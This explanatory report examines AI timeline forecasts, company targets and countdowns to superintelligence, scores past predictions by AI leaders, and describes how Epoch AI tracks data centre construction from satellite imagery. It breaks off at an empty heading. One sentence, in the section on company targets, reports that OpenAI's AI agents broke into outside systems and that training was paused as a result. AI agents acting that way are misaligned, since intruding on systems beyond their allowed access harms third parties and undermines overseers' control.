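# AI timelines, computing milestones and the case against fixed countdowns to superintelligence

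## What timelines, milestones and countdowns are

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as doing a programmer's whole job or outperforming the best human experts at nearly every mental task. Careful forecasters assign probabilities to different dates. A countdown is a cruder estimate that puts the milestone a fixed time away, with no range or conditions.

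Two statements from 2026 about nearly the same event show the difference. In February Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, told the *Financial Times* that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants and other people who work at a computer "within the next 12 to 18 months". In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65% in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They also thought that AI able to take over AI research would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".

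Suleyman's window closes in August 2027, only four months before the forecasters' does. But Suleyman gave no odds or conditions, and he did not make quite clear what would happen. *AI's superintelligence gamble*, an essay in the newsletter Faster, Please!, asks whether he meant that AI would be able to do this work or that businesses would widely be using it to do so. Someone can doubt a countdown and still think that advanced AI is very close. Among the forecasters, Lifland and colleagues called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced AI.

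### Five kinds of dated statement

Journalists report at least five different things as "dates" for advanced AI. Asking what would show each statement wrong and who controls the outcome helps to tell them apart.

A probability distribution spreads 100% over the possible dates. The forecaster has almost no control over the outcome. No single outcome refutes the distribution unless the forecaster gave that outcome no chance, so the fair test is a long record, in which events given a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten. A single result can still count against the distribution if the forecaster gave it very little probability. In August 2026, the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model-based distributions gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by 1.7 times or more by November. Then METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, published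 estimates that implied a speedup of about that size, and Lifland and colleagues started looking for what was wrong with their model.

A scenario is a story about one way events could go, written by people who do not control those events. The best known is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027. When the group later published longer estimates, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described a "doom timeline" that had slipped. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when the scenario came out. Critics can fault a scenario by showing that its steps do not follow from one another or that events took a different course. A missed year is weaker evidence against it.

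Companies also set targets. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that his company had an internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and added that it might fail completely, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). If March 2028 passes without such a system, OpenAI will have missed its goal, but Altman will not have made a false prediction, because he never said success was likely. OpenAI also has a good deal of control over whether it meets the goal, since it decides how much to spend and, unless it publishes a test beforehand, what counts as success.

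Construction schedules are easier to check because they concern equipment at a known site. IBTimes UK's *'Probably Reaches 8 to 10GW'* compares a Texas regulatory filing, in which SpaceX proposed about 4.3 gigawatts of generating capacity for its Starbase computing campus, with a later post in which Elon Musk guessed 8 to 10 gigawatts. An inspector can compare the filing with what has been built, but Musk's post included no plan to inspect. The developer doesn't fully control the schedule, which also depends on suppliers, permitting offices and the electricity grid. Opening a building on time also doesn't show how capable the AI inside it will be.

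A countdown can be checked when its date arrives. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, Morris (2024) reported in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*. At Davos in January 2026, he said that it might happen by the end of that year and would happen "no later than next year", according to NDTV (2026). Musk hedged both times, with "my guess" and "might", but such hedges tend to get lost. NDTV's summary of the session, for example, gives his prediction as the end of 2026, without the "might". A countdown also implies that nobody controls the outcome, which is odd when the person giving it runs an AI company.

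### The milestones

A forecast date is only as clear as the milestone it refers to, and the most popular milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is among the vaguest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI*, a web page with a running percentage, requires only the level of an average human but adds the ability to act on the physical world. It defines superintelligence as a machine that performs like an expert in practically any field. The AI Futures Project has a separate name for roughly that level and reserves "superintelligence" for something well above it, so two people who give the same year for superintelligence may be predicting different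 levels of capability.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than by comparison with humans. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra used the term in 2020 for AI with at least as big an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning under uncertainty, offers several markers, including the global rate of technological progress doubling and half of all people becoming permanently unemployable.

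The AI Futures Project has largely replaced the term AGI with narrower milestones. The tests for the last four rows below come from its *AI Futures Model* (2025), and each evaluates the finished system as if someone had dropped it into the present day.

| Milestone | Meaning | Test or marker |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks; definitions vary | No agreed test |
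| Transformative AI | AI defined by its effect on the world | For example, technological progress runs at twice its earlier rate |
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human programmers than its AI ones | Using 5% of the company's computing power, it does as much coding as the human staff would without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human team working without AI | It chooses and interprets experiments as well as a staff in which everyone matched the best researcher |
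| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of US remote jobs |
| Superintelligence | AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional |

One person can give a different date for each row without contradiction. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's even-odds date for Automated Coder, as of April 2026, as mid-2028. His even-odds year for Top-Expert-Dominating AI that spring was 2030. An AI can write all of a company's code and still be bad at choosing experiments or practicing law. The dates only have to come in the right order. If an AI that beats experts at everything must also be able to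 code, the chance of having it by any given year cannot exceed the chance of having Automated Coder by then.

Wording alone can move a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work. They recommend distinguishing between what AI can do, where people deploy it, and how far society changes as a result. They also warn against blaming every disagreement on definitions, since people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

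### Median, mode and interval

Suppose a forecaster considers ten outcomes equally likely, with the milestone arriving in 2028, 2029, 2029, 2029, 2032, 2032, 2036, 2041, 2050 and 2080. These numbers are invented, but forecasts typically have this shape, with a cluster of early dates and a long tail of later ones.

The mode is the most likely single year, here 2029, with three of the ten outcomes. Only four of the ten fall by the end of 2029, so the forecaster thinks the milestone is more likely than not to come after its most likely year. The median, 2032, is the year by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. The 80% interval runs from the date with 10% cumulative probability to the date with 90%, here from the end of 2028 to the end of 2050, with one outcome before it and one after. The average of the ten is around 2039, later than both the mode and the median, because the single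 outcome in 2080 raises it.

The tail is long on one side because the milestone can be decades late but only a few years early, since it cannot arrive before today. Eli Lifland's December 2025 distribution for Automated Coder, published by the AI Futures Project, had its 10% point in mid-2027, its median in mid-2032 and its 90% point in 2085.

The median of a lopsided distribution can move later as time passes. If the invented forecaster reaches the end of 2029 and nothing has happened, six outcomes remain, and half of them fall by the end of 2036. The median is now four years later, although the forecaster has learned only that the early dates were wrong. The spread can widen too. The AI Futures Project told a reader that if timelines came to look longer, its forecasters might become less confident, because the probability would be spread over more years of the tail.

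A countdown clock shows the time left until one point on a forecast's probability distribution, so a viewer cannot tell whether the rest of the distribution spans three years or fifty. *I made this clock, counting down the time left*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presented a clock that took its date from Metaculus, a website that pools many people's forecasts.

### Units of computing power

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. Headlines often confuse FLOP, an amount of calculation, with FLOP per second, a speed.

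Effective compute also accounts for better algorithms. If a company trains a model with ten times as much compute, using algorithms that need only a third of the calculation for the same result, its effective compute rises thirtyfold. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate how much effective compute Automated Coder would require, then use their model to calculate when a company will have that much. Researchers can't measure effective compute directly because they have to infer the gain from algorithms.

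Companies own a mix of chips, so analysts convert them into H100 equivalents. The H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second in a number format common in AI training. A chip that is two and a half times as fast counts as 2.5 H100 equivalents. At 40% of top speed, 100,000 H100s would perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days. The unit does not account for memory or the connections between chips, either of which can slow a fast chip down.

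Facility power is the electricity that a data centre can draw, in megawatts or gigawatts. It is a popular measure because outsiders can often estimate it, but Barrientos, in *Elon Musk Says SpaceX Will Build More AI Computing Power*, points out that it does not measure how much AI work a site can do. A finished building may still lack chips, cooling equipment or a grid connection. Newer chips also do more calculation per watt, so a gigawatt supports more computing than it did a few years earlier.

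### What a countdown adds to a forecast

Anyone who gives a countdown claims that the milestone is precisely defined, that progress towards it runs at a known speed, and that nothing from outside will interfere. A forecaster doesn't need to make any of these claims.

Musk's own milestone shows that people can disagree about whether one has been reached. In November 2026, two days after Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude, Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that there was still no car able to drive itself in all conditions. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that Musk did not say which model he meant. The two men disagree about whether the prediction Musk made at Davos came true early or not at all, and checking the date cannot resolve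 that. Forethought compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers who climb into it cannot name the step at which they entered, though the cloud is real and they were right to rope up beforehand. A forecaster can deal with this by writing down a test in advance and admitting that it is somewhat arbitrary.

The speed of progress matters so much because progress compounds. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for the length of coding tasks AI can complete from 5.5 months to 4. For a milestone six doublings away, that revision alone shortens the wait from 33 months to 24. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly argues that small differences in acceleration grow into dramatic differences in the date. A forecaster can use a range of speeds to produce a range of dates, whereas a countdown allows only one.

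The remaining claim is that nobody will intervene to slow AI development. Mowshowitz expects timelines to lengthen if the AI companies or governments act together to limit the pace, and the AI Futures Project's forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher assumes they will not. Such conditional forecasts hold only if their stated assumptions do. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of OpenAI's foundation, gave another in November 2026. According to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development continued at its current pace. In the same interview he urged the companies to halt part of the research that makes AI more capable, which would end the pace his forecast assumes.

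## Dates and hardware targets announced by AI companies

The most quoted dates for advanced AI come from the people who run AI companies. Their statements may be forecasts, targets or sales pitches, and a single statement can be all three. In a sales pitch, a date or a quantity of hardware supports a request for money, chips or a change in the law.

### Millions of chips and a gigawatt a week

In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just come close to the best American models at lower cost. Amodei considered this normal because better methods cut the cost of any given level of ability, by his guess about fourfold a year. He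 added that bigger training runs give smoothly better results, and that companies spend the savings on smarter models, so total spending keeps rising.

That explains why companies will go on buying chips, but not why millions of chips should be enough. Amodei gave no calculation of the threshold, and someone could accept his reasoning about purchases and still expect AI to surpass humans in 2045. His two hardware figures, the number of chips and their cost, are also nearly equivalent. He valued 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100, at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each, so two million would cost $40 billion.

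The number of chips mattered more to Amodei's policy argument. He wanted stricter limits on chip sales to China, and he argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. If 50,000 chips were enough, export controls could hardly work. So his forecast was part of a pitch, though for a law rather than a product.

A year later Amodei used hardware differently, to predict how many copies of a capable AI a company could run once it had one. According to Fortune (2026), he predicted that by about 2027 computing clusters would be large enough to run millions of copies at superhuman speed. He relied on the trend in capabilities to predict when such an AI would arrive. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as writing that AI would be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years if the trend continued, "which is not certain".

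In *Abundant Intelligence*, a September 2025 post, Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted "a factory that can produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week". He said only that this would take years. A month later, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Wants To Get To $1 Trillion a Year in Infrastructure Spend*, he put OpenAI's existing commitments at about $1.4 trillion for roughly 30 gigawatts, or about $47 billion per gigawatt, and hoped eventually to pay around $20 billion per gigawatt. A gigawatt a week would cost about $1 trillion a year at the price Altman hopes for and about $2.4 trillion at the price implied by the existing commitments.

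"Maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer," Altman wrote, adding that the same amount might instead let AI tutor every student on earth. His proposed factory would produce ten gigawatts in ten weeks. He did not explain why a cure would need ten gigawatts rather than one or a hundred. He promised news about financing, because more compute was "the literal key to increasing revenue", and The Decoder linked the post to a planned $100 billion investment by Nvidia. The gigawatt-a-week goal is a construction target and a sales pitch, and it does not include a forecast of when AI will reach any milestone.

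Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, gave the largest figures. At an investment conference in Riyadh in October 2024, he said that superintelligence would arrive by 2035 and require 400 gigawatts of power, 200 million chips and $9 trillion. He defined superintelligence as AI 10,000 times as smart as a human, which no existing scale can measure. SoftBank raises and invests money for such projects, so his forecast was also partly a sales pitch.

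### Dates that rest on a trend or a judgement

In September 2024, Sam Altman wrote, "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)" (quoted in Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*). Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and four thousand is September 2035. Altman added that it might take longer, so the absence of superintelligence in 2035 would not disprove his forecast. He has also suggested that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close*, but nobody can check this without a unit of intellectual capacity.

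Altman's 2026 statements about whether AI had reached AGI or the singularity are hard to reconcile. He told Forbes that OpenAI had basically built AGI, or was very close, but days later called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", according to TechYes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. In July he said that the singularity had arrived, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, explains as the point at which AI surpasses humans. Although AGI comes before the singularity on the usual definitions, he told Heath (2026) in August, in *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot*, that OpenAI was "not quite yet" at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year.

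OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. But the August forecast was about a system that Altman "would call AGI", so whether it comes true depends on his opinion. OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, estimated that the company was about 80% of the way to AGI. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) notes that no scale exists for measuring such a percentage.

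The founders of Google DeepMind have been clearer about what they mean by AGI. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has proposed a severe test, which is to train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. According to a November 2026 report on Digg, Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, leaving 35% for later dates. He defines Minimal AGI as AI that can do the cognitive things people typically can. Both statements are forecasts, and the two men may not disagree, because Legg's earlier date is for an earlier milestone.

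Amodei has also given odds, though people repeat his dates more often. In March 2025 he said, with 70% to 80% confidence, that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners would arrive in "two years, three years, maybe four" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). The end of that range is March 2029, more than a year after the window in his January essay closes. In early 2026 he told Patel there was a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). Half of his remaining doubt was about disasters such as an invasion of Taiwan, where factories make most advanced chips. The rest was about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

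### How the dates already due have fared

| Statement | Kind | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025 | Forecast | Miss. In January 2026 Musk himself gave a later date |
| Altman, January 2025: AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change what companies produce | Forecast and sales case | Near miss. Heavy use came in 2026 |
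| Amodei, March 2025: AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | Forecast | Miss on the date. True at Anthropic by September 2026 |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI "may" be writing essentially all code in twelve months | Hedged forecast | Did not happen, though "may" allowed for that |
| Zuckerberg, April 2025: AI doing "maybe half" the development on one project within a year | Forecast | Unscored. He gave no way to count |
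| OpenAI, October 2025: an intern-level AI researcher by September 2026 | Target | Hit, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| Altman, late 2025: very surprised if no models by 2030 can do things people cannot | Forecast | Hit early, on loose wording |

Altman's own account supports the verdict on agents. In December 2026, he recalled that at the start of the year people used models for some coding but did not commonly have them build entire applications, as quoted in Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). His 2030 forecast, which he gave to the newspaper Die Welt and Fortune repeated, was easier to meet. Alpöge's proof, with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859, arguably meets it. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain a language for checking every step of a proof by computer, certified the proof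 as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) quotes the prediction about coding by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta.

The two forecasts that came true had terms that were easy to meet, and the forecasts with a number and a near deadline did worst. Seven statements are too few to estimate a success rate, particularly since reporters tend to revisit the most striking ones.

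Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code is the most instructive case because people have checked it closely. He made it on 10 March 2025, and its window closed that September. In October he said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then, when the interviewer pressed him, said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published just over seven months after the prediction, put the company's average nearer 50%. That estimate counts lines merged into the shared code. Including every throwaway script would bring the share closer to 90%, but few listeners would have understood the claim that way.

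Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, expected the true figure to reach 90% between nine and fifteen months after Amodei's prediction. In its October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, eighteen months after the prediction. The filing is better evidence than a remark in an interview because a company faces legal penalties for misleading investors in one. At Anthropic, then, Amodei's prediction came true between a few months and a year late.

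The wider industry is harder to judge. AI Productivity's *Dario Amodei Predicted AI Would Write All Code in 12 Months* concluded after a year that the prediction had gone badly, citing figures that AI wrote about 25% of code at Google and 30% at Microsoft. But the Google figure dates from late 2024, before Amodei spoke, and the Microsoft figure from mid-2025, so neither shows how much code AI was writing at those companies in March 2026.

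Redwood Research interpreted Amodei's prediction as about a 65% chance that AI would write 90% of lines of code within six months, so one late result does not count heavily against him. The group was more troubled that he claimed success and did not clearly retract the claim. It also warned that reaching 90% probably meant less than a doubling of engineers' productivity, since AI makes it easy to produce low-value code. Amodei later called the share of lines "a very weak criterion".

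### Grading the research intern

In October 2025, Altman announced OpenAI's two research goals. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, he said "We think it is plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. The Information attributed the same dates to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and called them a "very specific prediction" of what OpenAI expected. OpenAI itself calls them goals. These descriptions give quite different impressions of the company's confidence.

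On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had met the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman's statement in October 2025 had not included a test. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result itself.

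The published evidence shows a large change in how OpenAI works. The median researcher's use of AI agents was modest in January, but by mid-August it was worth more than $600 a day at the prices outside customers pay. By then, the research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this ratio measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

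Success rates are more relevant, and OpenAI found that they generally rose from January to July among tasks whose outcome it could establish. Even so, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Human interns need help too, so the interventions don't refute OpenAI's claim, but outsiders still can't tell how reliably the system does the longer tasks, lasting a few days, that OpenAI's definition includes. OpenAI appears to have met an undemanding definition on time, but nobody outside the company has checked this.

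The 2028 goal differs from the first because the automated researcher would set its own research questions, as Fortune (2026) reported. In August 2026, high-level planning was still a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents wrote, and people decided which ideas to pursue. Reaching the first goal on schedule is therefore only modest evidence that the second will be reached on schedule.

### Incentives and inside knowledge

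Company leaders benefit from predicting early dates. Altman wrote of "a few thousand days" while OpenAI was trying to raise between $6 billion and $6.5 billion, as TechSpot noted. Futurism made a similar point about his January 2025 claim to know how to build AGI, which it said suited a company whose plan depended on ever more money and computing power. Early dates also help with hiring, since engineers who believe the decisive years are close have a reason to join now. And a company that wants to sell shares will get a better price if buyers expect its product to do most of the world's office work by 2028.

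This makes the dates less informative, though it doesn't show that they are wrong. If a leader would have named 2027 whatever the laboratory's results were, the date gives no information about those results. There are some signs that leaders would have spoken differently had they seen less progress. Lockwood, who keeps a list of such predictions by year, found that talk of superintelligence had scaled back significantly in 2025, when Altman called AGI "not a super-useful term". Amodei has said publicly that progress might stop and that people might spend ten years laughing at him. However, his handling of the code prediction suggests that he would not have spoken differently.

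Leaders of AI companies also know things that outsiders don't. In August 2026 Altman said he expected Astra, then unreleased, to be the first OpenAI model able to invent new things in a way that mattered, and the company showed TIME a group of 16 agents working together on a research-level mathematics problem. About a week later OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra and presented it as the start of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Altman had good grounds for his confidence about the next model. But from an unreleased model, a company's staff learn what the public will have in a few months and much less about 2028.

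The best evidence for trusting AI company leaders' longer-range forecasts is their early belief in scaling, the idea that more computing power and data would keep making AI better. Amodei says that in 2019, when almost nobody else took the idea seriously, he gave it about a 50% chance. He says he also expected that within five years models would be earning billions of dollars and helping people to code, which turned out to be right. This is his own recollection, and he is also a selected example, since people who bet on the wrong idea in 2019 don't run leading AI companies today. Still, anyone who dismissed scaling made a far larger error than any Amodei has made since.

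The code prediction fits both readings. Redwood Research, an outsider, was closer on the date than Amodei, but Amodei was much closer than anyone who thought AI would not write most of a leading company's code this decade. Redwood took his central guess to be about four and a half months, and the actual wait was between two and four times that. Altman's remark about agents was also right about the direction and early about the date. Two cases are too few to produce a correction factor for forecasts of superintelligence, but they are a reason to take the direction of the leaders' forecasts more seriously than the years they give.

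### Why a sincere target says little about the date

Companies usually announce targets without saying how likely they are to meet them. Some managers set dates they expect to meet nine times in ten, while others set dates they expect to miss, because an ambitious deadline makes people work faster. OpenAI's target of March 2028 could therefore be a late estimate with a good margin for delay, or a date by which the company gives itself perhaps a one-in-five chance of success. Altman's word "plausible" fits either reading, although his warning that the company might fail completely suggests the second. A long record of past targets would settle the matter, but OpenAI has only one graded research goal of this kind, which it graded itself.

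A target is better evidence of a company's effort than of when it will succeed. Altman called these goals the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research programme, so the company will put money and staff towards them, which raises the chance of success somewhat. But OpenAI can also change its plans. In the summer of 2026 it paused one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks after its agents had broken into outside systems, and it says it will slow or stop again if it can't make its systems safe enough. Meeting the March 2028 target depends on no such pause lasting long.

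Outsiders would learn more from short-term forecasts with published tests than from announced dates and hardware targets. Redwood Research asks company heads to predict developments over the next three to twelve months, such as which software tasks AI will do unaided or how much faster it will make their own engineers. It worries that criticism like its own will discourage them from making predictions, and it has promised to praise those who try.

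## What data centre construction schedules can show

Outsiders can photograph a company's building sites, though they can't measure how seriously it takes a target. A large AI data centre usually takes a year or more to build, needs rows of outdoor fans to remove its heat, and normally requires a public permit for its backup generators. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, uses this evidence to estimate when construction of the largest sites started, when they began running and how much computing power they hold.

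### How Epoch tracks a site

Satellite pictures taken over several months show when a builder clears the land, finishes the roofs and installs cooling units. Permits show what the developer plans to build. Because diesel generators pollute the air, an American developer normally has to tell the local authority how many it wants and how large they are. Developers often size these generators to power the whole site at peak demand.

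Cooling equipment is a good guide to how much computing a finished building can support, because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a formula, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, that uses a unit's type and the number and size of its fans to predict how much heat it can remove. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow given in a permit for the building converts to almost exactly the same figure.

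Epoch uses the cooling capacity to estimate IT power, the electricity that the computers alone can draw. It multiplies this by 1.2 to 1.4 to get facility power, which includes cooling and lighting. Then it infers the type of chip from what the owner has recently bought and converts the total into H100 equivalents.

Each step adds error. A cooling unit can remove twice or half as much heat as the formula predicts, depending on how hard the operator runs the fans. Epoch's results have fallen between 77% and 118% of the reference figures it could find, but it also used those figures to tune the formula, which makes the formula look more accurate than it is. Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a building they now estimate at 369 megawatts of IT power. The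 formula doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

Epoch dates three milestones for each site. It dates the start of construction from the first visible clearing or building work, and first operation from the earliest sign that computers are running. The last milestone is 1 gigawatt of facility power, even if the developer plans to build more.

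The date of first operation is often the least certain, since a satellite photograph doesn't show whether the computers inside are on. By default, Epoch assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing, so some published dates are based on a rule of thumb. Infrared cameras can provide better evidence. Drone footage from 31 August 2026 showed hot roof vents on four of six tent-like buildings at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio. About 69% of the turbine capacity at the power plant next door was running, which is consistent with four of the six buildings being in use.

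The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch publishes its methodology but does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. That makes its work harder to repeat. But a separate satellite analysis by Cleanview, a firm that tracks power and data centre projects, reached the same date as Epoch for the first site to pass 1 gigawatt.

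### How long the largest sites took

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) listed five American sites that would probably pass 1 gigawatt during 2026 and gave a month for each. The table compares those forecasts with Epoch's later construction logs: *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *Colossus 2*, *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, *Meta Prometheus* and *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The logs give IT power, so the outcomes in the table allow for the usual overheads.

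| Site | Construction start | First operation | Forecast for 1 gigawatt | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | February 2024 | June 2025 | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | February 2025 | October 2025 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia (Microsoft) | April 2023 | October 2025 | March 2026, borderline | Not yet |
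| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | April 2022 | Autumn 2025 | May 2026 | Not yet |
| Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | May 2024 | September 2025 | July 2026 | November 2026, by estimate |

Epoch forecast when five data centres would pass 1 gigawatt, and all five forecasts were too early. Three sites passed it two to four months late, and two have not passed it. The sites were already half-built and visible from above when Epoch made the forecasts. Epoch forecast New Carlisle's date only two months ahead and was still two months too early. Its forecast of size was more accurate. It expected Colossus 2 to be the most powerful site of 2026, with 1.4 million H100 equivalents, and now ranks it first with 1.475 million.

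Build times varied a great deal. Colossus 2 went from cleared land to running computers in under eight months, helped by an existing building on the site, while Prometheus took about three and a half years. The three sites that reached 1 gigawatt needed roughly 15, 25 and 29 months from the start of construction. Colossus 2 was the fastest of the three, but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX, had projected 12 months for it.

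Taken together, the sites form a smoother trend. Epoch found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had grown about 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. The estimate is based on about ten record-holding sites, whose sizes and dates are uncertain. When Epoch randomly varied these in 1,000 simulations, most growth rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year, or a doubling every five to ten months.

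The trend line also doesn't show pauses in growth. Epoch expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and then expects a jump to between 3 and 4 million H100 equivalents around the end of that year. The trend line's figure for mid-2027 therefore probably won't match the size of any actual data centre.

### Announced, contracted, powered and in use

A gigawatt in a press release can refer to an intention, a signed agreement, a building with working chips and power, or electricity that computers are using. The amounts at these stages can differ by a factor of ten or more.

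In January 2025, for example, OpenAI committed to "securing" 10 gigawatts of American AI infrastructure by 2029 through Stargate, its largest building programme. OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (29 April 2026) that it had already passed 10 gigawatts and had added more than 3 in the previous 90 days. The post does not list the sites or define "securing". But nobody has built 3 gigawatts in 90 days, so the figure must consist mostly of agreements to build or rent.

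Twelve days earlier, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) had reviewed the seven American Stargate sites, which were planned to total more than 9 gigawatts of facility power. Only Abilene was running, at an estimated 0.6 gigawatts. After Oracle, which owns the chips there, posted that 200 megawatts were operational, Epoch cut its estimate to about 0.3 gigawatts of facility power, according to its *Changelog*. So when OpenAI declared its goal met, its Stargate sites were running at about 3% of the goal. OpenAI also had computing elsewhere, probably including Microsoft's Atlanta site. It met the goal as worded, three years early, but readers who took "infrastructure" to mean working computers would have been badly misled.

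Oracle told investors on 10 September that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, with 618 megawatts of IT power, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two began running around the start of November. That would bring the site to about 1.2 gigawatts of facility power, four times the April figure. The next sites were much further behind. Epoch's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* and *OpenAI Stargate Milam*, both about sites in Texas, list no power online in July 2026, and Epoch saw no working buildings at the New Mexico site in June.

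Even at a powered site, average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, according to Epoch. At that rate, Abilene, with a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, would draw 0.7 to 1 gigawatt on average.

Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that developers will build half of all proposed projects above 100 megawatts and that half of those will reach their planned power, so about 25% of the planned power will come into use. This figure excludes power from sites that open smaller than planned, so the true share could be higher. Epoch's list is a safer basis for a forecast because it includes a planned site only once construction has started.

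### Why sites opened late or early in 2026

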